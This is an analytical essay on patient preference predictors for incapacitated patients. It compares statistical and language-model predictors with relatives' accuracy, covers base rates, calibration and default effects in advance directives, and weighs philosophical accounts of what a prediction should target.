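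An earlier experiment by the same team shows how strongly people's own wishes can influence what they recommend for patients. Vasquez reports in *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients* that among respondents who wanted only comfort care for themselves, 11% recommended life-extending care for patients with dementia. Among those who would want their own lives extended even with a disability, 51% did. For patients without dementia, the shares were 49% and 92%. Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024) found in *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?* that respondents tended to follow their own preferences when the patient's wishes were unclear.

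Neither experiment measured accuracy, because the patients were imaginary and had no real answers to match. The respondents were also members of the public giving advice about a stranger, without the strain a daughter feels when deciding for her mother. Using one's own wishes as a guide isn't always a mistake. If the daughter shares most of her mother's values, her own wishes are decent evidence of her mother's. But they mislead her where the two differ, and she may not know where they do.

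### How the predictors work

The simplest predictor is a rule about what most people want. Shalowitz and colleagues built one from opinion surveys, which showed that most Americans regard being permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate as being as bad as death or worse. The rule predicts that a patient would accept life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of recovering those abilities, and would otherwise refuse it. It makes the same prediction for every patient with the same prognosis.

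Rid and Wendler's patient preference predictor uses facts about the person as well as their medical situation. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, researchers first survey many people about their age, education, religion, health, attitudes and relevant experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various scenarios. They then work out which characteristics go with which choices. When a patient loses the capacity to make decisions, a clinician enters the patient's characteristics and medical situation, and the model estimates the probability that the patient would want a given treatment.

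Suppose a 70-year-old man with a doctorate and severe Alzheimer's disease develops pneumonia, an example that Shalowitz and colleagues use. If 90% of similar men would not want antibiotics in that situation, the model puts the chance that he would refuse them at about 90%. A survey will contain few people who match him in every respect, so statisticians usually estimate how much each characteristic matters across the whole sample. A common formula for this is logistic regression:

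P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a characteristic, such as age, and each b is a weight estimated from the survey data. A characteristic that makes no difference to people's choices gets a weight near zero, so using the model doesn't require assuming that everyone of one religion or sex thinks alike.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed the personalised predictor, or P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, partly in answer to critics who objected to deciding a person's treatment on the basis of group statistics. The P4 would use a language model, which assigns probabilities to possible next words. Developers would fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a smaller set of texts by or about the patient, making it more likely to produce the words the patient would have used. A clinician would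 then describe the medical situation to the model and ask what the patient would choose.

Earp and colleagues accept Sharadin's point that a model's output can change with the politeness or word choice of the request, which have nothing to do with the patient. One remedy is to ask in many different wordings and combine the answers. As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

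A P4 also needs material that bears on the decision. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* is sceptical of models fine-tuned on a patient's digital footprint, such as social media posts. Most people post little about ventilators, so a third design collects the evidence directly, by putting dilemmas to the person while they can still answer. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, describes a language model that learns from structured scenarios how someone trades off longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others. The model then applies those priorities to new medical situations and lists the values behind each suggestion. This design requires planning ahead, so it would be no use to the woman in intensive care, who never used it.

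### The scores so far

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) built the first machine-learning predictor of this kind. They used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans, and tried to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used data that a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added richer information about the person's own preferences. They divided the sample into five parts and tested the models on each part in turn after training them on the other four, so that no model was tested on people it had been trained on.

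The best average accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models were more accurate than the participants' partners. This is good evidence that a model can match relatives on one question in one country, but we can't infer from it how well the same method would predict choices about a tracheostomy, where fewer people have a settled view.

Language models have reached similar scores using a person's earlier choices. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng, *Value in Health*, 2026) tested GPT-4 in a discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people repeatedly choose between options described by a few features. An earlier study from the same group, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, used 50 synthetic patients derived from the choices of real ones. Each answered 48 questions about cancer treatments that differed in survival, health limitations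 and cost, and GPT-4 used some of each patient's answers to predict the rest.

In Cheng's paper, GPT-4 was right 70.5% of the time in one experiment (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 72.7%) and 69.9% in another. With five sample answers, it was right only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Ten sample answers raised this to 64%, and adding more made little difference. GPT-4 did better when the two treatments differed more obviously. It dates from 2023 and is several generations old, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models could do.

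A newer model won't necessarily make good use of a person's answers, though. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested language models on choices about which patient should receive a donated organ, and reports that showing the models 20 of a respondent's earlier choices barely improved their predictions of the others. Those 20 choices did contain useful information that the language models didn't use, because a small neural network that learned from them got 82% right when respondents had to pick a patient and 76% when the format allowed for indecision. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, by contrast, Claude used 13 earlier choices about as well as a standard economic model did, so the problem may lie in the particular models or the kind of choice.

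The highest scores come from the smallest studies. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports 86.7% agreement between 15 people and the AI agents they trained to act as their personal proxies. If that means 13 of the 15 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 96%. Agreement is also an easier test than prediction if people see the agent's answer before giving their own, because a well-phrased answer can persuade them.

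In August 2026 Thiha and colleagues reported a direct comparison with 12 pairs of patients and surrogates. A model correctly predicted 81.7% of the patients' choices, compared with 55.0% for relatives alone and 61.7% for relatives who had seen the model's prediction. Those percentages match 49, 33 and 37 correct answers out of 60, which would be five questions per patient. If all 60 answers were independent, the 95% intervals would be roughly 70% to 90% for the model and 42% to 67% for relatives alone. Answers from the same patient are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

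Even so, the model's lead over the relatives is large enough to take seriously. But these relatives did much worse than the usual 68%, and a different dozen might have come closer to the model's accuracy. Seeing the model's prediction gave them only four more correct answers out of 60, which could easily be chance. The relatives evidently often overrode the model when it was right, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to combine its predictions with relatives' judgment.

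### Would guessing the majority do as well?

If 97 patients in 100 want a treatment, anyone can predict their choices with 97% accuracy by saying "yes" every time. A score therefore means little until we know how the patients' answers were divided. When Shalowitz and colleagues applied their simple rule to scenarios from the earlier studies, it predicted 78.5% of patients' choices, against 78.4% for surrogates on the same scenarios. Years of living with the patient had given the surrogates no measurable advantage over a summary of opinion polls. (Both scores are higher than 68%, probably because the scenarios that suited the comparison were easier ones.)

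That test somewhat favored the rule. Many scenarios didn't state the odds of recovery, so the researchers had the rule predict acceptance when the description was hopeful and refusal when it was bleak. They applied this policy to scenarios they could already read, although most people would treat a vague prognosis the same way.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a stroke study in which 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered four choices involving tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots. The surrogates' overall accuracy was 76.5%, which is much less impressive when compared with the accuracy of always guessing the patients' most common answer, calculated here from the study's counts.

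| Choice offered | Most common answer | Surrogates' accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the most common answer | Patients who chose otherwise, and how many of them surrogates got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | tPA | 96% | 97.5% | 1 of 5 |
| tPA or a procedure to remove the clot | tPA | 87% | 90.5% | 2 of 19 |
| tPA or a standard randomised trial | tPA | 74% | 78.5% | 9 of 43 |
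| tPA or an adaptive trial | The trial | 49% | 58% | 41 of 84 |

On every question, the surrogates predicted patients' choices less accurately than a forecaster who always picked the most popular answer would have. The forecaster would have to know in advance which answer was popular, which would have been hard to guess for the adaptive trial, but anyone could have guessed that most people prefer a drug to no treatment.

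Researchers often correct for lopsided answers with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement we would expect by chance, given how often each side says "yes". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the choice between tPA and no treatment, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates said "yes", so they would agree about 95.1% of the time by chance. The observed agreement of 96% gives a kappa of only 0.18. For the adaptive trial, kappa was −0.02.

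Always guessing the majority's choice is more accurate for some treatments than for others. In *Older patients and intensive care*, 74.4% of patients would accept admission to intensive care, but only 46.6% would accept artificial nutrition. A predictor with 70% accuracy would therefore do about four points worse than guessing the majority's choice on the first question and nearly 17 points better on the second. About a third of patients would accept all five measures and one in seven would refuse all five, so more than half would accept some but not others.

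The 70.6% accuracy that Starke and colleagues achieved should also be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer. If 60% of the Swiss participants had given that answer about resuscitation, the best model would have beaten guessing by more than ten percentage points, but if 70% had, the gain would have been less than one point. The models' advantage over partners is harder to dismiss because both predicted the same people's answers to the same question, but the stroke study shows that relatives can be easy to outperform.

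### How consistent are patients themselves?

A predictor can't be right every time if patients don't always give the same answer. If researchers gave people the same scenario twice, two weeks apart, and 80% answered the same way both times, it would be unfair to expect a daughter or a model to predict 95% of the answers correctly.

A predictor's accuracy can be somewhat higher than retest agreement. Suppose each person chooses between two answers, giving their usual one with probability m. Two answers from the same person then match with probability r = m² + (1 − m)². A perfect predictor would always name the usual answer and be right with probability m. If r is 0.8, m is about 0.89, so a perfect predictor would be right about 89% of the time, while people would repeat their own answers only 80% of the time.

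If instead 60% of people always gave the same answer and the other 40% were equally likely to give either answer each time, retest agreement would again be 80%, but no predictor could be more than 80% accurate. In practice the ceiling on accuracy would lie between these two cases, so researchers need to know how the inconsistency is spread across people as well as how much of it there is.

In a study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, a language model personalised with interviews matched people's answers to a general social survey 85% as often as the people matched their own earlier answers. Earp and colleagues cite this study as showing about 85% accuracy in predicting attitudes and values, which they describe as approaching people's agreement with themselves after two weeks. But the 85% is a ratio, so the model's raw accuracy was lower, and the survey wasn't about treatment choices.

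Studies of treatment choices should report the same ratio. If patients give the same answer about a tracheostomy 80% of the time when asked again, relatives who predict their answers correctly 68% of the time also score 0.85. A longer gap between the two interviews would make the ratio harder to interpret, because over a year some people will have changed their minds for good reasons.

### Who do the errors fall on?

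In a national survey of 1,311 American adults that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. If 1,000 patients divided the same way, a predictor that always predicted "refuse" would be right about 750 of them and wrong about all 250 who would want to stay alive. A predictor that correctly identified 150 of those 250, but wrongly predicted "accept" for 150 of the others, would also be right about 750.

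Both predictors are 75% accurate, but the first is always wrong for patients with unusual wishes, while the second is right for 60% of them. The surrogates in the stroke study were closer to the first. They recognised one of the five patients who would have refused tPA when the alternative was no treatment. A prediction matters most for those five, because doctors would have treated the others correctly without one. Reports of a predictor's accuracy should therefore give separate figures for people who accept a treatment and people who refuse it.

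Much of the evidence that language models can predict individual patients' choices is weak. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that earlier work reached around 70% accuracy on data in which patients had similar preferences, and that it was unclear whether the models could predict individuals who differ from one another. If everybody in a test weighs survival against cost in roughly the same way, a model can do well by learning that one pattern.

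Doctors would also want to know how far to trust a particular forecast. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, of all the patients to whom it gives a 70% chance of refusing, 70% would refuse. An uncalibrated model might give those patients a 95% chance instead. The daughter could reasonably set aside her own impression if a calibrated model gave a 95% chance, but a 55% forecast should hardly change her mind. An accuracy score misses this difference because it counts both forecasts as "refuse".

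Good calibration doesn't show that a model can predict individual patients' wishes. If 75% of the 1,000 comatose patients would refuse treatment, a model that gave every patient a 75% chance of refusing would be perfectly calibrated overall, but it couldn't distinguish those who would refuse from those who wouldn't. Suppose 100 of the patients belong to a religious community in which 90% would want to stay alive. The model would still give each of them a 75% chance of refusing, when the true figure is 10%. Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledged that some cultural and religious groups have systematically different wishes about end-of-life care, and that they lacked the data to account for these differences in their rule.

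So a hospital would have to check calibration within groups, but it can't do that for every combination of traits because the groups soon become too small. The woman in intensive care belongs to many groups, and she may be unusual in a way the developers didn't record, whichever groups they checked.

Asking a language model the same question repeatedly measures how consistent the model is, so the share of "refuse" answers is not a reliable estimate of the probability that a patient would refuse. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) put 50 medical dilemmas to 12 language models, ten times each, and to 25 physicians. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Yet the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and was no less consistent where the physicians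 were more divided.

### The patient's values or the model's?

If a P4 has very little to go on, perhaps a few emails and a form, it will still produce an answer, based mostly on what the language model would have predicted for anyone. That default comes from the language model's training and differs from one company's model to the next, whereas the population model's default is the average of a survey that anyone can inspect.

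In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) measured how aggressively four language models recommended treatment by default in a cancer case and a cardiology case, and how far a patient's stated values shifted those recommendations. In some trials, the case notes included a statement from the patient, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. The models rated the aggressiveness of their own recommendations from 1 to 5. With no stated preferences, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0.

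When the notes included the patient's values, every model acknowledged them every time, but the ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. (Basu's text also gives 3% to 7%, which doesn't fit the paper's own index.) DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in the direction the patient's values implied, while Gemini 3 Pro's did so in 62.5% of the cases where a direction was expected. Instructing GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before reasoning made it slightly less responsive to them.

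A small shift may be reasonable, since a doctor might change the advice only a little if a patient with chest pain said she preferred natural remedies. With two cases and one run per condition, the study can't separate differences between models from quirks of the cases, and the aggressiveness scores are the models' own ratings. The better supported finding is that a model's explanation doesn't reliably show whether the patient's values affected its answer, because the explanations mentioned those values whether or not the recommendation changed much.

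Chandak and colleagues' results on the models' defaults were more reassuring. They used each model's choices across the 50 dilemmas to estimate how much weight it gave to autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Most models fell within the range of the physicians in their panel and still responded to changes in details relevant to those values. But physicians differ in their priorities, whereas a hospital that used one model for everyone would apply the same priorities to all its patients.

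Both studies had models give medical advice, not predict what a patient would choose. A model could recommend surgery and still correctly predict that the patient would refuse it. The worry applies to predictions only if the model's own leanings affect them, and nobody has yet shown how often that happens with treatment choices.

Developers could test whether a predictor's forecast depends on the individual patient by running it with her own data, with no personal data and with a stranger's. If the forecast hardly changes, it doesn't depend on her data. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, giving Claude a person's earlier choices raised its accuracy by only nine points over giving it nothing. A hospital that saw only the final score might have greatly overestimated how much the predictions reflected its individual patients.

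### Trying it in a hospital

The best-known attempt to build such a system for actual patients is at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. This Week Health's *Physicians Debate Use of Digital "Clones" to Assist With Medical Decisions* identifies the researcher as Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, which first appeared in Ars Technica, reports that Ahmad had spent most of the year in a "conceptual phase", working towards tests on past records. The models use data the hospital already collects, such as injury severity, medical history, earlier treatment choices and demographic details. The aim is to predict patients' preferences correctly about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as relatives do now.

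*Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that predictors are still not used in clinics because their designers ignore the setting, timing and people involved. Its example is neuro-intensive care, where families and doctors must decide quickly after a severe brain injury. A model that needs weeks of interviews, or that predicts only whether someone would want resuscitation, wouldn't help much in deciding whether to perform a tracheostomy.

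Ahmad can check a prediction only if the patient survives and later says whether it was right, which will bias the results. Patients who would have refused treatment, and whose doctors respected that, will mostly be dead. The survivors will include many who received treatment and are glad to be alive, so a model that predicted "accept" for everyone could look very accurate.

Earp and colleagues suggest getting round this problem by studying people who are known to be close to losing capacity, such as some people expecting major surgery or in the early stages of dementia. Researchers would make the prediction from older data, ask the person shortly before they lost the ability to decide, and ask again if they recovered. A related idea, from Ballantyne and Style, is to have a P4 fill in a draft advance directive that the person then corrects. The corrections would record the model's errors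 while the person could still point them out.

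## What should a prediction for an incapacitated patient aim at?

A person who corrects a draft advance directive may be telling its developers what she would say if a doctor asked her tomorrow, what she wants now that she has thought about it, or what kind of life she wants her treatment to serve. Before the developers can count the draft's errors, they have to decide which of these it should have matched.

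Proposals for predictors tend not to specify what the prediction should aim at. Earp and colleagues want care to match the preferences and values that a patient had when last autonomous, but at one point they write "held or endorsed", and people hold many preferences that they don't endorse. For the woman in intensive care, a model could predict the answer she would have given, her considered preference, or the kind of life she endorsed for herself. The predictors that researchers have tested so far predict answers, because surveys collect answers.

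### Answers that depend on the form

*Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) tested how far a form can shape such answers. The participants were 132 outpatients aged 50 or over with incurable chest diseases, mostly lung cancer and other serious lung conditions. None already had an advance directive, and the ones they completed for the experiment were real.

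Each patient received one of three forms at random. One was already marked with an X to choose comfort as the overall goal of care and to decline life-sustaining treatments such as a feeding tube. Another was marked to choose extending life as the goal and to accept those treatments. The third, the standard form, had no marks. All three offered the same options, and patients could cross out a marked choice and initial a different one.

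| Form | Chose comfort, among patients who returned the form | Chose comfort, among everyone given the form | Declined a feeding tube | Declined resuscitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort already marked | 77% | 50% | 54% | 42% |
| Nothing marked | 61% | 47% | 45% | 32% |
| Extending life already marked | 43% | 31% | 26% | 20% |

The last two columns cover only the 94 patients who returned usable forms. The numbers choosing comfort work out to 20 of 26 on the comfort form, 20 of 33 on the unmarked form and 15 of 35 on the life-extending form. Since the same number chose comfort on the first two forms, the gap between 77% and 61% comes from how many patients returned each one. The drop on the life-extending form is better supported because it also appears among everyone who received a form. That comparison probably understates the effect, since it counts everyone who didn't return a form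 as not wanting comfort care.

If the three groups were otherwise alike, we can estimate how many people the form influenced. About 43% chose comfort even when they had to cross something out to do so, and about 23% didn't choose it even when it was already marked. The remaining third or so would have chosen whichever option was already marked. These estimates are rough because the sample is small, but they suggest that many patients had firm preferences and many others didn't.

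After the forms came back, a researcher phoned the patients, explained the defaults, read their choices back to them and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Two of 95 asked to reconsider, and neither changed a treatment choice. Two months later, patients in all three groups were about equally satisfied with their planning. So people given different forms made different choices and then stood by them. A phone call isn't deep reflection, but this result counts against the idea that asking people to confirm their answers will reveal what they wanted all along.

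Later studies found similar effects. *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020) reports a larger trial, with 515 seriously ill patients from 20 clinics. Halpern says in *Ethics of default options for advance directives* that the defaults again strongly influenced what patients chose. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* found that 66% of Chinese cancer patients chose to extend life when that was the default, compared with 58.1% and 37.2% on two forms with no default. The large gap between the two forms with no default suggests that other features of a form, or chance, can also change the answers substantially.

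Suppose one hospital trains a predictor on the comfort form and another trains one on the life-extending form. With no other information about a patient, the first model would predict that she wants comfort care and the second that she doesn't. Each model would be right about most patients who filled in its own hospital's form, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem. Across all three forms, 55 of 94 patients (59%) chose comfort, but that figure would have been lower if the researchers had handed out more life-extending forms.

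The developers could record which form each person used and have the model adjust for it. But they would then have to say which form the forecast is for, and the woman in intensive care never filled one in. Running the forecast for every version of the form would be more useful. If the forecast changed between versions, her doctors would know she probably belonged to the third of patients whose choices could change with the form.

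### Answers that change over time

Answers to these questions are fairly stable, though far from fixed. A 2014 review by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues found that in 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of end-of-life preferences stayed the same over time. Preferences were more stable among seriously ill people than among older adults without serious illness, and people were more likely to stick with refusing treatment than with accepting it.

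Some of the changes follow a pattern. Peter Ditto and colleagues (2006) interviewed older adults repeatedly and found that, soon after a hospital stay, people were less keen on resuscitation and artificial feeding than before. Several months later, their answers had largely returned to what they were before the stay. A model trained on interviews with recently discharged patients would therefore predict more refusals than one trained on interviews with the same people half a year later.

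Even a stable answer may rest on a poor understanding of the options. In a survey published by Gregory Samsa and colleagues in 1998, 45% of people at increased risk of stroke rated a major stroke as worse than death. Few people know what life after a major stroke is like until they have lived it, and there is evidence that healthy people imagine serious illness as worse than it turns out to be. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) had dialysis patients and healthy people record their moods during ordinary life, and found no sign that the patients were less happy. Healthy people who were asked to imagine being on dialysis predicted that they would be much less happy than the patients were.

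This doesn't show that life after a severe stroke is good, because dialysis leaves a person able to talk and think, and the people worst affected by a stroke can't fill in questionnaires about their mood. But a model trained on healthy people's answers learns what they would refuse, including what they would refuse because they imagined it wrongly. The model can correctly predict that the woman would have said "I'd rather die than live like that" without anybody checking what she took "like that" to mean.

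### Is there a fact to predict?

So far we have assumed that "what she would have decided" refers to one particular decision. Taken literally, the phrase leads to an absurd result, because if the woman were competent, she presumably wouldn't have had the stroke and wouldn't need a tracheostomy. The usual fix is to imagine a situation as much like hers as possible, except that she can decide. Johansson and Broström accept that this kind of fix may solve the logical problem, but argue that its supporters overlook why anyone should care what she would have decided.

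Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, argue that the standard is "indeterminate in content". A surrogate has to imagine the patient as competent, but the standard doesn't specify how competent she is, what she believes, what mood she is in or what is going on around her. Asking what she would have decided is then like asking how long she would have taken to run a race of unspecified length.

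There are several ways to complete the question:

- What would she have decided when she was last competent? On the morning of the stroke she was tired and in a bad temper, and would have told the doctor to leave her alone.
- What would she have decided at the height of her powers? At 50 she might have wanted every chance of recovery.
- What would she have decided if she had acted in character? She would have refused on Monday and come round by Wednesday.
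- What would she have decided in good conditions, rested, well informed and under no pressure? That depends on facts about the tube that she never learned.

All four answers could be correct, because they answer different questions. A surrogate who knew everything about her life, or a flawless model, would still need someone to specify which question to answer.

The indeterminacy matters most for patients with no settled view, who are also the most likely to follow the default on a form. How we complete the question makes no difference for a lifelong Jehovah's Witness, who would refuse a blood transfusion whether tired or rested, at 50 or at 71.

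The choice of target also affects how we read tests of accuracy. *When Life Imitates Art* (2014) criticizes research on surrogates for its many "Newlywed Game" designs, named after the television show in which couples guess each other's answers. A participant in such a test gives her actual preference, in her current mood, about an imaginary illness, which isn't the same as the preference she would have if she were really ill and able to decide. A relative could therefore guess wrong in the test and still be right about what she would choose in the hospital.

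Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, raises a similar difficulty about models. Developers must choose which facts about a patient to include and how to weigh them, and more than one set of choices may be reasonable. Data can help set the weights, but only after someone has decided what counts as a correct prediction.

One reply to the indeterminacy argument is to write the missing conditions into the standard. Andersson and Johansson (2018), in *Substituted Decision Making and the Dispositional Choice Account*, don't mention the argument, but their account amounts to an answer to it. (Kjell Arne Johansson is not the Johansson who worked with Broström.) Their standard is the patient's dispositional choice, which is what she would choose now if she had the capacity to decide, remembered what she used to want, knew all the relevant facts and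 understood how each outcome would feel from day to day. Just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, on this view an unconscious woman can be disposed to choose the tracheostomy even though she can't currently choose anything.

Their argument starts by asking how an unconscious person can have interests. They favour the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins's principle that something can be good in itself for someone at a given time only if she responds positively to it, or would if she were aware of it. They argue that if we are willing to say what an unconscious patient would respond to, we should be just as willing to say what she would choose. Her past choices then matter only as evidence of what she would choose. They even apply the account to premature babies, who have never chosen anything, provided that the babies will become conscious if they survive.

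Andersson and Johansson are right that the question of what someone would choose can be coherent even if we can't find out the answer, but it may still have no single answer. A premature baby could grow up to be many different adults, depending on her parents, her friends and her luck, and these adults might choose differently. The 71-year-old's history rules out most of the alternatives, so the account works much better for her. Even so, Sobel's objection about comparing lives from the inside applies to the idea of her being fully aware of what it would be like to live with a severe stroke.

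The conditions also need a defence. Andersson and Johansson could have asked, just as precisely, what she would choose in her usual mood, knowing what she usually knew. They chose better conditions because choices made in them seem to deserve more weight. In effect, they aim to predict her considered preference instead of her answer.

### The life she endorsed

In *Clarifying substituted judgement*, Phillips and Wendler (2014) argue against aiming at the decision the patient would have made if competent. They trace substituted judgment to English property cases such as *Ex parte Whitbread* (1815). Courts at the time could spend an incompetent person's money only for that person's benefit, even when he would clearly have wanted to help relatives in need. Substituted judgment allowed judges to take his wishes into account. When American courts applied the idea to medicine, the *Saikewicz* court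 (1977) wrote of the decision the patient would have made if competent, while the *Eichner* court (1980) wrote of the patient's best interests. The *Saikewicz* version became standard.

Under Phillips and Wendler's endorsed life approach, the surrogate picks the option that best promotes the life the patient valued for herself, including the effect she wanted to have on other people. For example, she may have prized her independence, or believed in fighting on however poor the odds. Asking what the patient would decide is still a useful rule of thumb, because people mostly choose in line with their values, but Phillips and Wendler describe cases where it fails.

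Suppose a patient who always avoided needles is now unconscious and needs antibiotics through a drip. If she could speak, she would refuse. If she held a religious belief that medicine should not invade the body, her surrogate has a strong reason to refuse for her. But she may simply have been afraid, and have thought the fear baseless and regretted it all her life. She can't feel that fear now, and Phillips and Wendler think it would not respect her to turn down the drip because she could never bring herself to accept one.

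They treat errors of judgement the same way. If a patient often got probabilities wrong, or was swayed towards whichever option a doctor described as avoiding harm, her surrogate needn't repeat the mistake when deciding for her. This would also deal with the defaults in Halpern and colleagues' experiment, because hardly anyone's idea of a good life includes accepting whatever option a hospital has already marked on a form.

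The approach also partly answers the question of which period's values should count. Phillips and Wendler would use the values the patient held most recently while competent, just as doctors follow the latest of several conflicting directives. It would be wrong to treat a competent woman of 60 according to the values she held at 30. They concede that a person's last competent moment can't capture everything she endorsed, since people endorse different things at different times, but values she is known to have abandoned shouldn't count. They also set aside patients who lack capacity but can still object, for example by saying they don't want to go to hospital.

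The life a person valued doesn't always favor one option. It doesn't determine which socks she should wear, for example, and Phillips and Wendler think predicting which pair she would have picked has no value for her once she can no longer choose. The same may be true of some treatments, so a model built for this target would need a third possible output besides "accept" and "refuse", for cases where either option fits the life she valued.

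The idea has spread beyond the debate between its proponents and critics. *Surrogate Decision-Making in Carceral Healthcare*, a paper on patients in prison, says a good surrogate should ideally have, among other things, a sense of the type of life the patient endorsed.

Dresser (2015), in *Substituted judgment in real life*, doubted that the new wording would change much, because conscientious relatives already think about the patient's values. Dresser also suggested that how a patient lived may be the most genuine sign of what she valued. Phillips and Wendler agreed in their reply, *Clarifying and defending the endorsed life approach to surrogate decision-making*, that surrogates should use how she lived as evidence. But they pointed out that it is only evidence, and that being easier to observe doesn't make it more important than her values when the two differ.

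This distinction would be hard to build into a predictor, because its data come mostly from how the patient lived. Hospital records show that she missed appointments, and her emails show that she snapped at her daughter, but they may not show whether she was sorry afterwards. Developers could ask people about their regrets while they still have capacity, but a model trained on old files will tend to treat habits as values.

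A more basic problem arises if the woman valued independence partly because she wrongly imagined that depending on others would be unbearable. Phillips and Wendler want surrogates to work from the life she endorsed, not from guesses about what she would think now. Surrogates can then easily correct a mistake about how to get the life she valued, but it is much less clear what they should do about a mistaken picture of the life she rejected. Her considered preference would reflect the corrected picture, so it seems the better target on this point.

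### Staying true to the life she led

The philosopher Daniel Brudney argued in 2009 that the reason to ask what an incapacitated patient would choose is to keep her life authentic. In his view, we can't be deferring to her will, because she can't currently exercise it, but we can still treat her as the particular person she has been. *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* describes this as a shift from what she would choose at a given moment to what she would want done. Brudney thinks authenticity is easier to override than a competent person's own decision. If the patient's outlook rested on false beliefs or poor reasoning, her best interests may matter more, and her family's interests may sometimes be decisive.

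Phillips and Wendler object that a surrogate who continues a patient's life as he led it may also continue his faults. They describe a man who loved his family but, under the stress of medical decisions, got angry with them and ignored their interests. He always apologised and wished he had kept his temper. If his surrogate carries on the life he led, she will ignore his family too, although he would have hated that. Brudney's response suggests that he might agree, since he is concerned with how well a life fits the person's own beliefs and values. The two views may be closer than they first appeared.

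Brudney returned to the subject in "Substituted Judgment and The Paradigm Case Mistake" (2025). "Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths", an editorial in the *American Journal of Bioethics* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025), sets out Brudney's argument, which compares two Jehovah's Witnesses who would both refuse a transfusion. One has been devout for many years. The other converted recently, isn't especially devout, and has belonged to several other faiths. The usual standard gives both refusals the same force. Brudney thinks the first refusal should nearly settle the matter and the second may count for fairly little.

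He explains the difference by four features of a person's values, which he calls axes of authenticity. Two concern unity, namely whether the values have held together over time and whether they fit with one another at a given time. The other two are how far the person affirmed the values on reflection and how committed she was to them. The long-standing Witness scores highly on all four and is the paradigm case of the paper's title. Most patients don't score so highly, and it is a mistake to treat their likely choices as if they did.

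Moore and colleagues describe the published responses as ambivalent. Some commentators insisted on working out what the patient would have wanted and then doing it. Sulmasy and Snyder, who have long favoured a standard based on the patient's good as an individual, warned of false accuracy and false certainty. Even commentators who shared Brudney's doubts were reluctant to give up the idea that treatment should follow a person's own values. The editors thought that only Lantos fully faced the possibility that some of the uncertainty will remain however well people explain their values to others.

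Moore and colleagues end by asking whether relatives and doctors might benefit from struggling with the question together, even if they can't answer it accurately. If so, a forecast delivered in seconds could remove the part of the process that mattered. This is a fair worry about how hospitals use predictors, but it is hard to see why a relative should have to guess if better evidence is available.

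A model might correctly predict, with 95% confidence each time, that both Witnesses would refuse, without showing how they differ. To capture the difference on Brudney's axes, developers would need the model to estimate how long each patient had held the belief and how much it mattered to them, as well as what they would say. The woman in intensive care might score low on anything to do with breathing tubes, which she had probably never thought about, and high on her attachment to her family, so her doctors would do better to start from that attachment.

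### Predicting how she would rate her life

Developers could predict how the patient would feel about her life after treatment instead of what she would choose, as *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (Balch, Chatham and colleagues, 2024) proposes. Patient-reported outcome measures are questionnaires in which people score their own pain, mobility or quality of life. Balch and colleagues reason that if we knew how someone like the patient would rate her life after an operation, we would know whether she would prefer to have it. Researchers can later check a predicted rating with patients who recover, which they can't do with a hypothetical choice.

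One review covered 68 studies that used machine learning to make such predictions. Nearly half concerned orthopaedic surgery on limbs, such as knee replacements. Researchers often score these models by how likely they are to rank a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best models in the studies averaged 0.78, ranging from 0.42 to 0.94. Only six studies explicitly addressed fairness between groups, and none examined whether the predictions changed how doctors treated patients.

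In the studies that checked, the patient's own ratings from before the event were usually the most important information. A woman who arrives unconscious can't supply those. If she had filled in a questionnaire at a check-up the year before, the model could start from that, but a severe stroke will change her life far more than a new knee would.

A forecast of her rating would have the same weakness as a forecast that she would be glad of the operation, because if she dies there will be no rating to compare it with. It could also miss what matters most to a patient. A Jehovah's Witness might recover completely after a transfusion, report excellent health, and still believe that the doctors had done something terrible to him.

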